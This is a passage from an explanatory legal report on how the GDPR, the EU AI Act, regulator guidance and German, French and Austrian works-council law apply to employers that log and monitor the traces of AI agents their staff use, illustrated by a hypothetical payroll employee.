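The Convention binds states, but national courts must respect it when they decide disputes between employees and private companies. The judgment lists six factors that these courts should examine, and an employer can also use them in the GDPR balancing test.

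| Factor in *Bărbulescu* | Applied to the payroll trace |
|---|---|
| Did the employer give clear notice in advance of the monitoring and its nature? | "We log AI use" would not tell Dana that an analyst may read her instructions. |
| How far did the monitoring go? Did it cover content or only the flow of messages, how long did it last, and how many people saw the results? | Storing every prompt indefinitely is far more intrusive than opening one flagged trace. |
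| Did the employer have legitimate reasons? Reading content requires weightier ones. | An email that almost went to the whole payroll list is a specific reason to open this trace. |
| Would a less intrusive method have worked? | A program could check the recipients and database queries before anyone reads Dana's words. |
| What were the consequences for the employee, and how did the employer use the results? | Fixing the agent's mailing list costs Dana nothing. A reprimand for avoiding Martin would. |
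| Did the employee have adequate safeguards? | A second person could have to approve access to the text and to Dana's name. |

The factors cannot be added up into a score. The judges were also considering private messages to family, whereas Dana was writing to a company tool about company work, so she can expect less privacy. Even so, her work request put a private matter into the record.

For metadata, the French data protection authority (CNIL)'s decision against Amazon France Logistique is more instructive. The company runs Amazon's warehouses in France, where workers scan each item with a handheld device. In December 2023, the CNIL fined it €32 million, mainly over what it did with the scanner data. One indicator flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. A second flagged a scanner inactive for ten minutes or more, and a third recorded interruptions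 of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed scanner data to manage parcels and quality in real time. It found these three indicators excessive, partly because workers might have to justify every short break. It also objected that Amazon kept all the data and the resulting statistics for 31 days. The CNIL further found that Amazon had not properly informed temporary workers until April 2020, and that its video surveillance lacked adequate notice and security. Amazon called the conclusions factually incorrect and reserved the right to appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which can annul or reduce such fines, so Amazon may not have had to pay the full €32 million.

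The CNIL found that scanner timings alone could be too intrusive, even though the scanners didn't record what workers were thinking or saying. Flagging a worker for scanning too quickly is similar to flagging Dana's three-second approval, since both treat speed as a sign of carelessness. The comparison is limited because the scanner tracked a warehouse worker's pace through most of the shift, while the trace covers only the time when Dana uses an agent. That difference will shrink as employees do more of their work through agents.

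### What to record, what to tell employees, and when to delete

Once the employer has a legal basis, it must decide how much to collect. Data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs. Data may be inadequate if the employer records too little. For example, a log that omitted the recipients of Dana's email could not be used to check whether the agent sent it to the right people.

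The AEPD advises employers to log only the information essential for an adequate level of traceability and security, and to pseudonymise it. For the payroll trace, the company could record which tables the agent queried and how many rows came back, but leave out the fourteen salaries, which would also protect Dana's colleagues. It could replace Dana's address with a code and store the key separately, so that an analyst looks her up only when the case requires it.

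When several departments share a language model, the AEPD recommends a selective "no log" policy. The shared model would record each request's origin and type, and the content would go into a separate log for each activity. Payroll's prompts would then be subject to payroll's access rules. The AEPD warns that shared components can become collection points for information about people from many unrelated activities. Without separate logs, the model's log could combine Dana's questions about salaries, the sales team's questions about customers and personnel staff's questions about a grievance.

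An employer has to inform people before or when it collects their data. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026) stresses that, under the Spanish guidance, this duty covers the employees who use an agent as well as the people whose data it handles. Dana's employer should tell her what the trace includes, why and for how long the company keeps it, who receives it, and how she can exercise her rights. The fourteen new starters need information too, particularly if their salary data goes to an outside AI provider.

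In *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU held that the duty to inform applies when an organisation collects the data, and depends on whether the organisation, not the recipient, can identify the person. If the payroll company plans to send coded traces to an outside monitoring firm, it would have to list the firm in its notice to Dana, by name or at least by category. This applies even if the firm could never identify Dana, because the company knows who she is.

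The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. An employer may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, and the AEPD calls for strict deadlines for each category of data and each component. For example, the payroll company might delete the text of ordinary runs after a month, keep a record of which account opened which table for a year, and hold flagged traces until the investigation ends. It would have to justify each period. OpenAI took two months to notice the Medicare break-in, and that delay is a reason to keep an agent's tool calls for longer, but a weaker reason to keep employees' prompts.

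In the Amazon decision, the CNIL objected to keeping such detailed data about every worker for 31 days when less detailed figures would have served Amazon's purposes. The decision does not make 31 days a legal limit. A security team looking for slow attacks could have a better reason to keep records for that long, provided that supervisors did not have access to them.

Deleting one copy of a record may leave others in place. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note that France's AI and Digital Council (CIANum) published with the CNIL, gives the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder she shares with an agent and then cannot easily tell whether it is also gone from the agent's memory. Dana's message could likewise remain in the model provider's records or in a compliance mailbox after the company had cleared its telemetry, so a retention schedule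 has to list every place where the text goes.

### The impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of what an organisation plans to do with personal data, whether it needs to, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how to reduce the risk. The GDPR requires one before processing starts if the risk to people is likely to be high. The AEPD says that using an agent does not automatically trigger this duty, because much depends on the task and the system. It adds that an organisation should review an existing assessment when it introduces an agent into work the assessment already covers.

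An employer that keeps every employee's traces would probably have to do an assessment. EU guidance from 2017 lists systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity as an example of processing that is likely to need one. It treats employees as vulnerable because they cannot easily object to what their employer does. For payroll, the assessment should cover Dana as well as the people whose salaries the agent handles. The AEPD warns that an agent's logs and memory can be used to build detailed profiles of its users, including employees.

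The payroll company would also have to decide what happens after a monitor flags a trace. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It would very likely cover automatically suspending Dana without pay, and it might cover automatically giving her a low rating that decided her bonus. It would not normally cover sending a flag to an analyst.

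Having an employee click "confirm" would not necessarily solve the problem. CIANum reads the CJEU's 2023 ruling on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA as requiring human intervention that is real and influences the final decision. The AEPD asks whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, enough training and information, independence from pressure, and enough time for each case. A personnel officer who approved fifty of the monitor's findings in ten minutes would not meet the time criterion.

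### What Dana can ask to see

Article 15 gives Dana the right to a copy of her personal data and an explanation of how the company uses them. The AEPD says that an access request can cover employees' prompts, but that the request should be "duly justified". But in a 2023 case about a patient who wanted his dental records to bring a claim, the CJEU held that people need not give reasons for an access request, even when their aim has nothing to do with data protection.

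In the payroll case, the copy should include Dana's instruction, her decisions on the two emails and any assessment of her that the monitor wrote. *Nowak* supports including the assessment, because both the candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's data. The company could withhold the fourteen salaries to protect her colleagues' rights. If Priya had complained about Dana in the same thread, the company would have to weigh Priya's rights against Dana's. Mondaq's *The Art of Staying Anonymous* predicts that *EDPS v SRB* will raise this problem for requests that cover work emails and internal messages, since an opinion relates to the person who expressed it.

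Dana may also be able to learn when and why someone opened her trace, for example on 14 November to review a security alert. In another 2023 case, a man who was both an employee and a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S asked who had looked at his customer records. The CJEU held that he could learn when and why his records had been consulted, but not normally the names of the staff who had acted on the bank's instructions.

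The GDPR also lets people correct inaccurate data, but under *Nowak* an exam candidate cannot use this right to replace wrong answers with correct ones. Similarly, Dana could not use it to rewrite a careless instruction. If the monitor's summary said that she had a medical condition when she was in fact taking her father to an appointment, she could have that corrected. Because the company relies on legitimate interest, she can also object to the processing on grounds relating to her own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for a legal claim.

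All this assumes that the company can find the data. The ICO warns that complex information flows between agents could make it harder to identify what an organisation holds about one user. A company that discovers this difficulty only when Dana's request arrives has designed its system badly, since both the British and Spanish regulators expect organisations to plan for such rights from the start.

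### What regulators said about agents in 2026

The British report came first, on 8 January, according to Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI*. The Spanish guidance followed in February and the French note on 20 July. None of them creates new law. The ICO says its report is not guidance or a statement of formal regulatory expectations, and Norton Rose Fulbright notes the French document is not binding. The Spanish text covers employers' logs in the most detail, and Freshfields advises companies across Europe to treat it as the current benchmark. The UK now has its own version of the GDPR, with largely the same principles.

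The regulators agree that an organisation remains responsible for what its agents do with personal data. Inside Privacy reports that the Dutch authority took the same position in February, when it warned about the security and privacy risks of highly autonomous agents with broad access to systems. How detailed the logs should be is much less settled.

The AEPD describes logs as both a safeguard and a danger. They let an organisation audit an agent's actions, assign responsibility and deter abuse, but they have a critical impact on users when they store information about them that "becomes hyper-surveillance and goes beyond preserving privacy and cybersecurity". The AEPD does not say when this happens. Elsewhere it asks for records of the information that all reasoning processes handle, the sources they consult and the services they use, which for Dana's agent would be nearly the whole trace.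 If an employee objected to an employer collecting everything, both could cite the guidance in support.

The two passages are easier to reconcile if we separate how much a system records from who may read it. An employer following the AEPD's advice on pseudonymisation, access and expiry could keep a detailed record of Dana's run for a short time and let only a few people read it. But recording would still not be harmless, because the AEPD treats storing all of a person's communications as an impact in its own right.

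The French note describes traceability from the user's side. For each task, the user should be able to see which personal data the agents used, which agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged, and in what order. Such a log helps Dana supervise the agent, and could also help her defend herself by showing that she refused the first email. The note does not call for her manager to see the same information, and it leaves the connection with employment rules for further work.

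The ICO, the British regulator, suggests in its report that organisations may need a separate system, possibly another agent, to monitor and interpret agents' logs and to intervene when necessary. But *Innovation opportunities*, another chapter of the report, lists "the extent and types of personal information storage and processing needed" to run and govern agents as a valuable area for research. Without that research, an employer can show that it considered necessity carefully, but it cannot point to an established minimum of personal information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, is preparing guidelines with the Commission on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. CIANum expected them by the end of 2026 and suggested that the Board address agents in later work.

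### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein* ("Data abuse at work could soon be harder to uncover"; Turki, 2026), the European Parliament was still discussing the package on 17 November 2026. The existing rules therefore still apply.

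The Commission presents the package as a way to simplify the law and make Europe more competitive. It estimates that the changes could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Access requests for agent records could be expensive to answer. If Dana asked for everything from two years of daily agent use, the employer would have to find thousands of prompts and remove colleagues' data from them.

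One proposed change would make it easier for organisations to refuse access requests that serve purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The Commission had not carried out an impact assessment, so the European Trade Union Institute commissioned Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec to study the likely effects. They took four workplace cases in which regulators had acted or workers had won, and asked what would have happened under the proposed rules.

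In one case, six Uber drivers wanted to know how the company's systems assigned trips, set prices and used ratings. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose some personal data and meaningful information about some automated decisions. In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. The court concluded that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement in three of those decisions.

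The study argues that results like these would be harder to obtain. Employers could refuse a request by saying that the worker wanted evidence for a lawsuit. The worker would then have to write a narrower request, challenge the refusal or pay for legal help. Ponce Del Castillo points out that an employee may correctly suspect unlawful monitoring but be unable to prove it. More than 100 civil society organisations have attacked the package as a covert weakening of Europe's digital protections.

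The study comes from an institute with a clear interest in the matter, and it applies a draft hypothetically to past cases, so it cannot show how courts would interpret the final text. The main concern it raises is still well founded, because employers hold the records and workers usually have no other copy. If Dana's company disciplined her over the payroll emails, the trace would be her best evidence that she had stopped the first one. She can request it for that reason today, but under the proposal the company could cite that reason to refuse.

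The first draft of the package would also add to the GDPR the principle that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. That could help outside monitoring firms argue that coded traces are not personal data for them. The duties of Dana's employer would change little, because it knows whose account the agent used.

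## What does the EU AI Act require and forbid?

The GDPR regulates what an employer does with personal data, while the EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The Act requires logs and human supervision for high-risk systems, which gives employers a reason to record more. But it also restricts the monitoring of employees, treating some AI monitoring as high-risk and banning one kind.

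### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Dana's employer would usually be a deployer.

Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their life. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists the required contents in detail only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. For systems used in employment, it does not explicitly require the logs to contain the text of anyone's instructions.

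Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must be aware of the tendency to trust machines too much.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official page with the text of that article, sets out the deployer's duties. An employer must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
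- monitor how the system operates, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk
- keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise
- inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system at work

Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for logs that the provider controls.

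Any duty to inform workers under the Act covers only high-risk systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024). Freshfields also finds it unclear whether Article 26 creates a duty of its own, because the article refers to existing EU and national procedures for informing workers.

### What applies today

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect a few days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in employment. According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This regulation is separate from the proposed GDPR amendments that the European Parliament was still discussing in November.

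The ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since 2 February 2025, and the postponement did not affect it. Employers must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, though the 2026 amendments clarify that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

Some systems may be exempt from the high-risk duties even after December 2027. If a provider has already put a type of system on the market by then, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. An employer could buy a monitor in 2028 and have no duties under Article 26 because the vendor sold the first copy in 2027. Vendors update such software constantly, so the exemption may not last long, but they could dispute whether a new language model is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

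The postponement also means that, until December 2027, employers cannot cite Articles 12 and 26 of the AI Act as a legal obligation that justifies keeping an agent's traces under the GDPR.

### Is an ordinary coding or office agent high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 4 covers employment, including recruitment, decisions about pay and promotion, some ways of allocating tasks, and monitoring workers. Writing code, repairing spreadsheets and sending email are not on the list.

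The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the Act's high-risk classification. The Commission published the draft in May and, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively.

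Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. In the Commission's examples, a tool that matches employees to free desks or suggests flights for business trips is not high-risk. A tool that distributes a law firm's cases according to each lawyer's billing hours and speed in answering email is high-risk, because it allocates work based on individual behaviour and can affect their careers.

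Dana's agent is closer to the desk-booking tool. It read fourteen salaries and fixed an export, but it did not decide what anyone would earn. If the agent is not high-risk, her employer cannot cite the Act's logging duty as a reason to keep the trace, even after December 2027, and would have to justify keeping it on other grounds, such as its legitimate interest in security.

However, one paragraph of the draft could bring many ordinary agents into the high-risk category. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent ranking job applicants. Read literally, the paragraph could make an office agent high-risk even at a company that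 uses it only to tidy spreadsheets. Providers can avoid this by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials, so an employer should check those materials before deciding that the logging duty does not apply.

An employer can also make an ordinary agent high-risk by changing its purpose. Suppose Martin sets up the office agent to rank his team for promotion. Under Article 25, the company could then take on a provider's duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. The original vendor would normally have to help, but the 2026 amendments exempt it if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

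Splitting the work among several agents would not avoid the rules. If one agent collected the traces, another summarised them and a third ranked the staff, the Commission would assess the three as a single system.

### When the monitor itself is high-risk

Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people at work. The European Commission reads "and" as "or", so systematic monitoring is enough, even without a formal evaluation or any resulting change to pay or working hours. A court could read the words more strictly, but a system that scores employees would be covered under either reading.

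In the draft, performance includes the number of tasks completed, speed and the quality of work. Behaviour includes punctuality, compliance with workplace rules and patterns of interaction with colleagues. An agent's trace contains evidence of nearly all of these, so a monitor's classification depends heavily on its intended use of that evidence.

The Commission places two kinds of monitoring relevant to agents outside point 4(b). One is monitoring solely for safety or to protect property and company assets. The other is monitoring that helps workers with their tasks and alerts only them, without pressing them to produce more. The Commission's example is a tool that stops information from going to the wrong recipients, a mistake that nearly happened with Dana's first email. The table applies the draft to four possible monitors.

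| What the monitor does | Likely classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| Warns Dana, and nobody else, that the agent's email would go to the whole payroll list | Not high-risk, because it supports her work and reports nothing to the employer |
| Tells a security analyst that the agent opened salary tables it did not need | Probably not high-risk, if the employer uses it only to protect company data |
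| Gives Dana a risk score based on her hours, the data she uses and her approvals | Probably high-risk, though the employer could argue that it only protects company assets |
| Ranks payroll staff by how quickly or carefully they approve the agent's actions | High-risk, because it evaluates their performance |

The risk score is difficult to classify because the Commission's draft gives "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behaviour but also exempts the protection of company assets. Software that looks for dishonest employees both profiles them and protects assets. The words "purely and exclusively" suggest that the exemption is narrow, and a score that follows a named person from month to month is hard to describe as only protecting assets.

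The second monitor in the table can also fall into the high-risk category. To judge the agent, it has to read Dana's instruction, and it may report that "the user told the agent to leave out her manager", which describes Dana's behaviour. The employer could reduce the risk by limiting the monitor's output to the agent's action and the permission it exceeded, and leaving any question about Dana to a human investigator. If the employer later used the monitor's flags in appraisals, it would have a problem under Article 25 as well as under the GDPR's limits on secondary use.

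Leaving the final decision to a manager would not change the classification. The European Commission looks at what the system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, such as those that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work. The Commission's example is software that turns attendance records into monthly reports, using only what employees entered themselves. A dashboard of approval times is less likely to qualify, because employees never entered those times and may not know they exist. If the dashboard also used them to assess each person's reliability, it would be profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal aspects. A system listed in Annex III that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

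Anthropic's smart reports are harder to classify. Under the draft, Anthropic's instruction not to use the reports to evaluate individuals would help the company only if its other documents and advertising were consistent with that instruction. An employer that turned names on and used the reports in appraisals could become the provider of a high-risk system.

### Monitors that label people as angry or stressed

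Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Large companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A system that falls under both the ban and the high-risk list is unlawful, whatever safeguards it has.

A monitor for agents could easily produce such labels. If Dana had corrected the agent five times, a language model summarising the session might write "user frustrated" or "user stressed". Whether the ban covers such a label depends on how the monitor produced it.

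The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural features, such as the face, the voice or the rhythm of typing. The article that contains the ban does not mention biometric data, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices interpret the ban as having the same limit. Under that interpretation, a monitor may not infer anger from how hard or fast Dana types, or from her voice when she dictates an instruction, but this ban does not cover inferring anger from her words alone.

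Relying on this distinction is risky for an employer because the distinction depends on non-binding guidelines, which add a condition that is not in the text of Article 5. A Commission spokesperson who discussed workplace law with Carolan in May mentioned the ban on inferring employees' emotions but not that condition.

It is also unclear whether "stressed" describes an emotion under the Act. The preamble lists anger as an emotion and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so detecting that a driver is drowsy is not emotion recognition. Stress appears in neither list. The European Commission wants "emotions" read broadly and would not let a company avoid the rules by calling anger an "attitude", so an employer would be unwise to assume that stress is only a physical state.

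Even if a label based on text is not banned, it may make the monitor high-risk because it evaluates behaviour, and a claim that someone is under stress may count as health data under the GDPR. The label may also be wrong. The Commission notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that systems for detecting emotions have limited reliability. Someone investigating the agent would learn more from "the user repeated the instruction five times", which requires no guess about Dana's mood.

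### Stronger national rules and the GDPR

The Act sets a minimum level of protection for workers. Article 2(11) allows the EU and its member states to keep or adopt laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. A country could therefore forbid a scoring system that the Act would permit with safeguards. Existing duties to consult works councils remain in place.

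Further EU rules may follow. In December 2025 the European Parliament voted 451 to 45 for proposals that include restrictions on automated hiring and firing decisions. The Commission told Carolan that it was considering a Quality Jobs Act for late 2026, which might cover the management of workers by algorithm.

The GDPR also continues to apply, with narrow exceptions. One exception lets companies use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias in an AI system. An employer might use such data to check whether a monitor flagged staff from one ethnic group more often than others.

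### Keeping logs and minimising them

From December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk monitor to rank its staff will have to keep the monitor's logs for at least six months. But the GDPR requires the employer to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs that data.

The conflict is limited, partly because the logs can protect the employee. If the monitor gave Dana a low score for her three-second approval, its log might be the only proof of how it reached that score. The duty to keep logs also covers only those that the high-risk system generates. An employer that uses a high-risk monitor to read an ordinary agent's traces must keep the monitor's logs, but the Act does not require it to keep the traces.

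The monitor's logs could still repeat long passages of what Dana typed. Since Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, not full text, the employer could choose a monitor that logs only codes, rule numbers and results, if these are enough to trace a fault. It should decide this before the monitor starts running, because Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs the system has generated, and cutting Dana's words out after a month might breach the six-month rule.

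The retention period is harder to settle. Article 26 makes the six months subject to other law, in particular "Union law on the protection of personal data". A law that sets a specific shorter period would clearly prevail, but the GDPR contains only a general principle that organisations should not keep data longer than necessary.

If that principle is enough, an employer that no longer needs a log after two months could delete it. The express mention of data protection law supports this reading. The argument against it is that a minimum period would mean little if each employer could decide to shorten it. On the stricter view, EU lawmakers have already decided that six months is necessary, and the GDPR limits what the logs contain, who may read them and how long the employer keeps them after the six months.

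The texts leave unclear which of these readings is correct. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, so the Commission may address the question before the duty begins. Until then, an employer planning to use such a monitor would be safer designing logs that it could justify keeping for six months.

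## What can works councils and unions decide?

Some of the national rules that the AI Act leaves in place give employees a collective say in monitoring. In Germany, Austria and several other countries, employees can elect a works council, which the employer must inform, consult or reach agreement with on certain matters. A trade union, which workers choose to join, negotiates collective agreements that can cover a whole industry. The GDPR lets Dana ask what her own trace contains, while a works council can negotiate, before anyone starts using the agent, what the company records about everyone in payroll.

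### Being informed, being consulted and having to agree

Suppose Dana's company is in Germany and has a works council. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) ranks the council's rights by strength, and the weakest is the right to information. While the company is still planning, it must explain what the agent does and how it will affect employees, and hand over the relevant documents. The AI Act's duty to tell workers about high-risk systems also falls into the information category.

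Consultation also requires the company to discuss the matter with the council. The council might propose leaving prompts out of the logs, and the company would have to consider the idea but could still reject it. Under co-determination, the company cannot go ahead until the council agrees.

If the employer and the works council cannot agree, either side can call in a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement. The works council can stop the employer from acting alone, but the committee may still approve the system over the council's objections.

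If an employer ignores co-determination, Covington notes that the works council can ask a labour court to block a new monitoring tool or suspend one already in use. A court may also decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

Few works council members could work out from a vendor's documentation what an agent's telemetry reveals. The council may bring in an outside expert whenever it has to assess AI, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* ("Artificial intelligence and co-determination"), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel et al., 2026). The employer cannot object that the council already knows enough, but the two sides must still agree on the expert and the cost. If they fail to agree, a labour court can intervene.

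### When does software count as monitoring?

The most important provision for agents is section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, which covers technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the law firm Luther's translation. An employer could argue that it bought an office agent to repair spreadsheets, not to monitor employees.

German courts reject that reply. The Federal Labour Court has held since the 1970s that a device only has to be suitable for monitoring, which Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* describes as a departure from the wording of the law. Gehrmann and colleagues add that it makes no difference whether the employer plans to use the data. The court is concerned about the pressure people feel when they know a system is recording them, which they can feel even if nobody opens the records.

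The court has applied the test broadly. In 2016 it gave a works council a say over the function that let visitors post comments on an employer's Facebook page, because customers could use it to complain about particular employees. In 2022 it applied the same provision to Microsoft Office 365. The dispute was over which works council should negotiate, and the court chose the company-wide one, partly because central administrators could monitor staff at every site. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* ("IT co-determination and AI") gives the more recent example of Microsoft's Copilot writing meeting minutes, which makes it possible to trace who said what.

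Dana's agent easily meets this test. Even with content recording off, the metadata includes her email address, her working times and every approval or refusal. The company would therefore need the works council's agreement even to record only metadata, although the council might accept that more readily than the recording of full prompts.

The test in section 87 is also wider than the AI Act's high-risk category. The Commission's draft guidelines would keep a monitor that only protects company assets out of that category, but section 87 has no such exception. A security monitor that flags the agent's unnecessary database queries could be outside the high-risk rules and still need the works council's consent, because its flags identify the person who started the run.

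If the company later wanted to use traces in appraisals, the council would have a second right. Section 94(2) requires its agreement to general principles for assessing staff, which Covington says include AI-based principles. Section 95 requires its agreement to guidelines on choosing people for dismissal or transfer. Martin's employer would have to negotiate with the council before introducing a rule that fast approvals lower an employee's rating.

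### The Hamburg ChatGPT decision

One early German ruling on AI tools nevertheless favored the employer. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe a global manufacturer of medical technology that let its staff use ChatGPT and similar tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and published guidelines for this use on its intranet. The group works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an interim injunction to block ChatGPT, and the court refused in January 2024.

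*Germany*, an article by Schulke and Papke, the lawyers who obtained the ruling, sets out the court's reasons. The council had relied on its right to agree rules of conduct, but the court found that the guidelines only dealt with how people did their work, which an employer may decide alone. The council had also relied on its rights in health protection, but the court saw no concrete risk to anyone's health.

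On monitoring, the court found that the company had not installed ChatGPT on its systems, did not provide accounts, and could not see what employees did in their private ones. OpenAI might record their use, but Freshfields explains that this did not count because the pressure of being monitored did not come from the employer. The company could see browser records, but it already had an agreement with the council about browsers.

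The court said that the company had to inform and consult the council about AI, but a breach of those duties would not have justified an injunction. The outcome of this case therefore depended on whether the council had a right of co-determination.

The main reason for the ruling does not apply to company accounts. If Dana logs in with an account that her employer pays for, administrators can see who used the agent and when, and may be able to retrieve what she typed. Freshfields expects co-determination to apply wherever the employer has such data, and reads the Hamburg decision as covering only employers that don't receive the data and couldn't get them from the provider by agreement. Schulke and Papke, who won the case and had good reason to read it broadly, also say that company accounts would need a different assessment. An employer that promises never to open its administrator logs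 would still have to negotiate, because co-determination depends only on whether it is able to open them.

Going back to private accounts would be a poor way to avoid the works council. Payroll data would end up in accounts the company cannot inspect, and if an agent sent salaries to the wrong person, nobody at the company could reconstruct how. Employers already have this problem with shadow AI, the AI tools that employees use for work without their employer's approval or knowledge. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a global study of 48,000 people in which 44 percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules.

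Canale and Soulis built a detector that searches Windows computers for unapproved agents every hour. It shows the user a notice to acknowledge, and it does not read content or block anything. This monitoring is mild, but the detector records that a particular person's computer was running an agent, so a German employer would probably need the works council's agreement to install it.

### France and Austria

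French law gives employees' representatives a weaker right. Under the Labour Code, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its elected staff committee, the *comité social et économique*, before it decides to introduce a means of monitoring staff, but the committee's opinion is not binding. The Code also requires every employer to tell an employee about a device before using it to collect information about that employee.

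A court can still stop an employer that skips the consultation. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended several AI tools that a company had begun piloting while it was still consulting the committee. The company argued that it was only experimenting, but the court treated the pilot as the start of the rollout because employees were already using the tools. A French payroll company that tried out an agent on Dana's team before the consultation ended would run the same risk.

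Austrian works councils come closer to having a true veto. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, explains in *Austria* (2023) that a technical system for controlling employees is unlawful without the works council's consent if it affects human dignity. Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance* adds that a measure that infringes dignity, rather than merely touching on it, is unlawful even with consent. When a measure needs consent on this ground, an Austrian employer cannot ask an arbitration board to overrule the council, whereas a German employer could ask the conciliation committee to do so. Where there is no works council, the employer needs each employee's consent.

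On 6 November, nine days after Anthropic made its smart reports generally available, the Austrian trade union federation, ÖGB (2026), used these rules to criticise them. Its digitalisation expert, Sebastian Klocker, objected that companies can use the reports to find out which uses of AI count as inefficient or private, and can attribute the results to individuals under some settings. He did not accept the assurance that the product is not meant for checking on individuals, and saw an obvious danger that companies would use it to monitor and rate their staff. The federation demands that employers involve works councils early, not only after they have bought and introduced the software.

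ÖGB lists recording an employee's performance through the equipment she works with, alongside video surveillance and GPS tracking, as an example of a measure that requires a works agreement. A smart report with names turned on fits this description well. A report that shows only what a team of two hundred people spent is much harder to describe as affecting anyone's dignity, so an Austrian works council would have a stronger case against the setting that shows names than against the product as a whole. ÖGB's legal point does not depend on misuse. It does not show that any company has misused a smart report, and the feature was probably too new for that.

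### What an agreement on agents could contain

Works councils and employers record what they agree in a works agreement, which binds the employer and applies to all covered employees. Several organisations publish model agreements for AI tools. *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026) ("Model works agreement on the use of AI"), from the Bavarian employers' association vbw, covers all employees except senior executives. HUMAINE, a publicly funded project in Bochum, publishes the *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026) ("Annotated model works agreement on AI"). Bitkom's guide recommends provisions on introducing and changing AI systems, monitoring behaviour and performance, the council's right to inspect, and settling disputes.

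The metalworkers' union IG Metall has itself introduced AI as an employer, with a staff of about 2,500. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern* ("How IG Metall introduced AI without unsettling its staff"), it first let people try the tools together in a protected setting, then used that experience to draw up binding agreements. The rules are meant to encourage more use of AI in general and to prevent it in some cases.

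The table shows an invented agreement for Dana's company. The last column gives an estimate of how far a German works council could insist on each clause if the dispute went to a conciliation committee, though the committee might still choose a compromise.

| Subject | Clause for the payroll company | Could the council insist? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | The company uses traces to investigate agent errors and security incidents. It uses totals, without names, to control costs. | Yes, because the clause limits how the company uses a monitoring system |
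| Access to names | Analysts see a code instead of Dana's name. To look her up, they need a written reason and a second person's approval. | Yes, for the same reason |
| Performance | Nobody may use working times, approval times or corrections in appraisals, pay decisions or layoffs. Attribution in smart reports stays off. | Yes. This is the central purpose of section 87(1) no. 6 |
| Retention | The company deletes the text of ordinary runs after 30 days and tool calls after a year. | Doubtful, after a 2024 ruling in Hesse |
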